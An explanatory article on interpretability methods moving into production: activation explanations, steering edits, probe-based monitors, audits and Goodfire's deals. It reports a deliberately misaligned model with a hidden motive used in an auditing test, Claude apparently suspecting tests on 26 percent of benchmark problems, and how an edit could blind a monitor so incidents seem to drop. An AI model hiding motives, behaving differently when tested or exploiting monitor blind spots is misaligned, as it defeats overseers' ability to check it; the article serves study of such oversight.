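The method helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or another language. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. Correcting the data addresses all the languages at once, whereas ablating a feature for Russian would have left the model still answering some English questions in other languages, such as Arabic or Korean.

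The same tool can also edit a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus to complete a rhyme that it seemed likely to end with "rabbit". They changed the written explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations:

Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time, and some of the results were odd. The team did this to check that the explanations reflect something the model uses, and did not claim to have found a better way to steer it.

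Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some evidence that the tool helps with audits. In one test, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive behind a deliberately misaligned model's strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool and less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools.

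The explanations also suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly, and the explanations sometimes include false details. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them in other ways.

By December, Anthropic was basing production monitors on tools of this kind, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Simpler monitors use probes. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new papers, describes work by Anthropic and Google DeepMind on making probes ready for production. A probe reads activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, whereas a separate language model that checks every request can double that cost.

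Monitoring has reached production before editing, which makes sense because a monitor can use any direction that reliably accompanies a behaviour, even one that does not cause it. Monitoring also leaves intact any useful information the direction carries. An edit needs a direction that causes the behaviour and does little else, and a mistaken edit affects every answer in which that direction matters. A monitor's mistakes are mostly false alarms and missed cases, which people can investigate afterwards.

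### What a production case can show about an edit

Cases like these can show that a method is useful without showing exactly what an edit does. The faulty translations were in the training data even if some of the explanations that led to them were inaccurate. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed a weakness in the tests, although nobody understands the mechanism. It is harder to show that a removal works in a deployed model, because developers usually change several things at once.

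Suppose that a model misbehaves in 8 percent of test conversations. Its developer removes a circuit, corrects some training data, rewrites the system prompt and adds a filter, and the rate falls to 1 percent. The edit may have done nearly all the work or none of it. To find out, the developer would have to keep the weights, prompts and filters the same and run the model with and without the edit:

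effect of the edit = rate with the edit − rate without it

Besides making this comparison, the developer would need to test random directions, which worked as well as the chosen ones in one of Farrell and colleagues' models, and check how the edit affected the model's other abilities.

Comparing a model's behaviour before and after an edit is harder in real use because people who get a refusal may rephrase the request or go elsewhere, so the requests change along with the model. Developers also see only the incidents that someone reports or a monitor detects. If 2 percent of conversations go wrong and the monitor catches half of them, the developer sees 1 percent. If an edit made the monitor catch only a quarter, the observed rate would fall to 0.5 percent with no improvement in behaviour. This could easily happen if the monitor reads the direction that the edit removes, because its reading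 would then stay constant whatever the model did.

Outsiders, who don't have the weights, need the developer to publish a controlled comparison or to let someone else carry one out.

### Goodfire's opposing bet

Goodfire is investing in detailed understanding, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made a lower priority. The company bases much of its hope on Cammarata's argument that a model's own neurons are already fairly easy to interpret. If he is right, an engineer could look for the source of a behaviour without first training a dictionary.

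The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The price OpenAI considered shows how much it might pay to understand its models better, but it is not evidence that Goodfire's methods work.

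On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced an arrangement with Goodfire that is narrower than an acquisition. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring systems. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover disputes, publication and conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest rules matter here because Anthropic backs Goodfire, and Goodfire was recently in talks about a sale to OpenAI. Embedded assessors could be well placed to run controlled comparisons that outsiders can't, though OpenAI's stated purpose for the programme is evaluation, not editing.

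Goodfire also worked on a different kind of repair with Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models together with their training data. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples used in preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers is better. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the general improvements from that training. The investigation of the stray Russian answers had also led back to training data.
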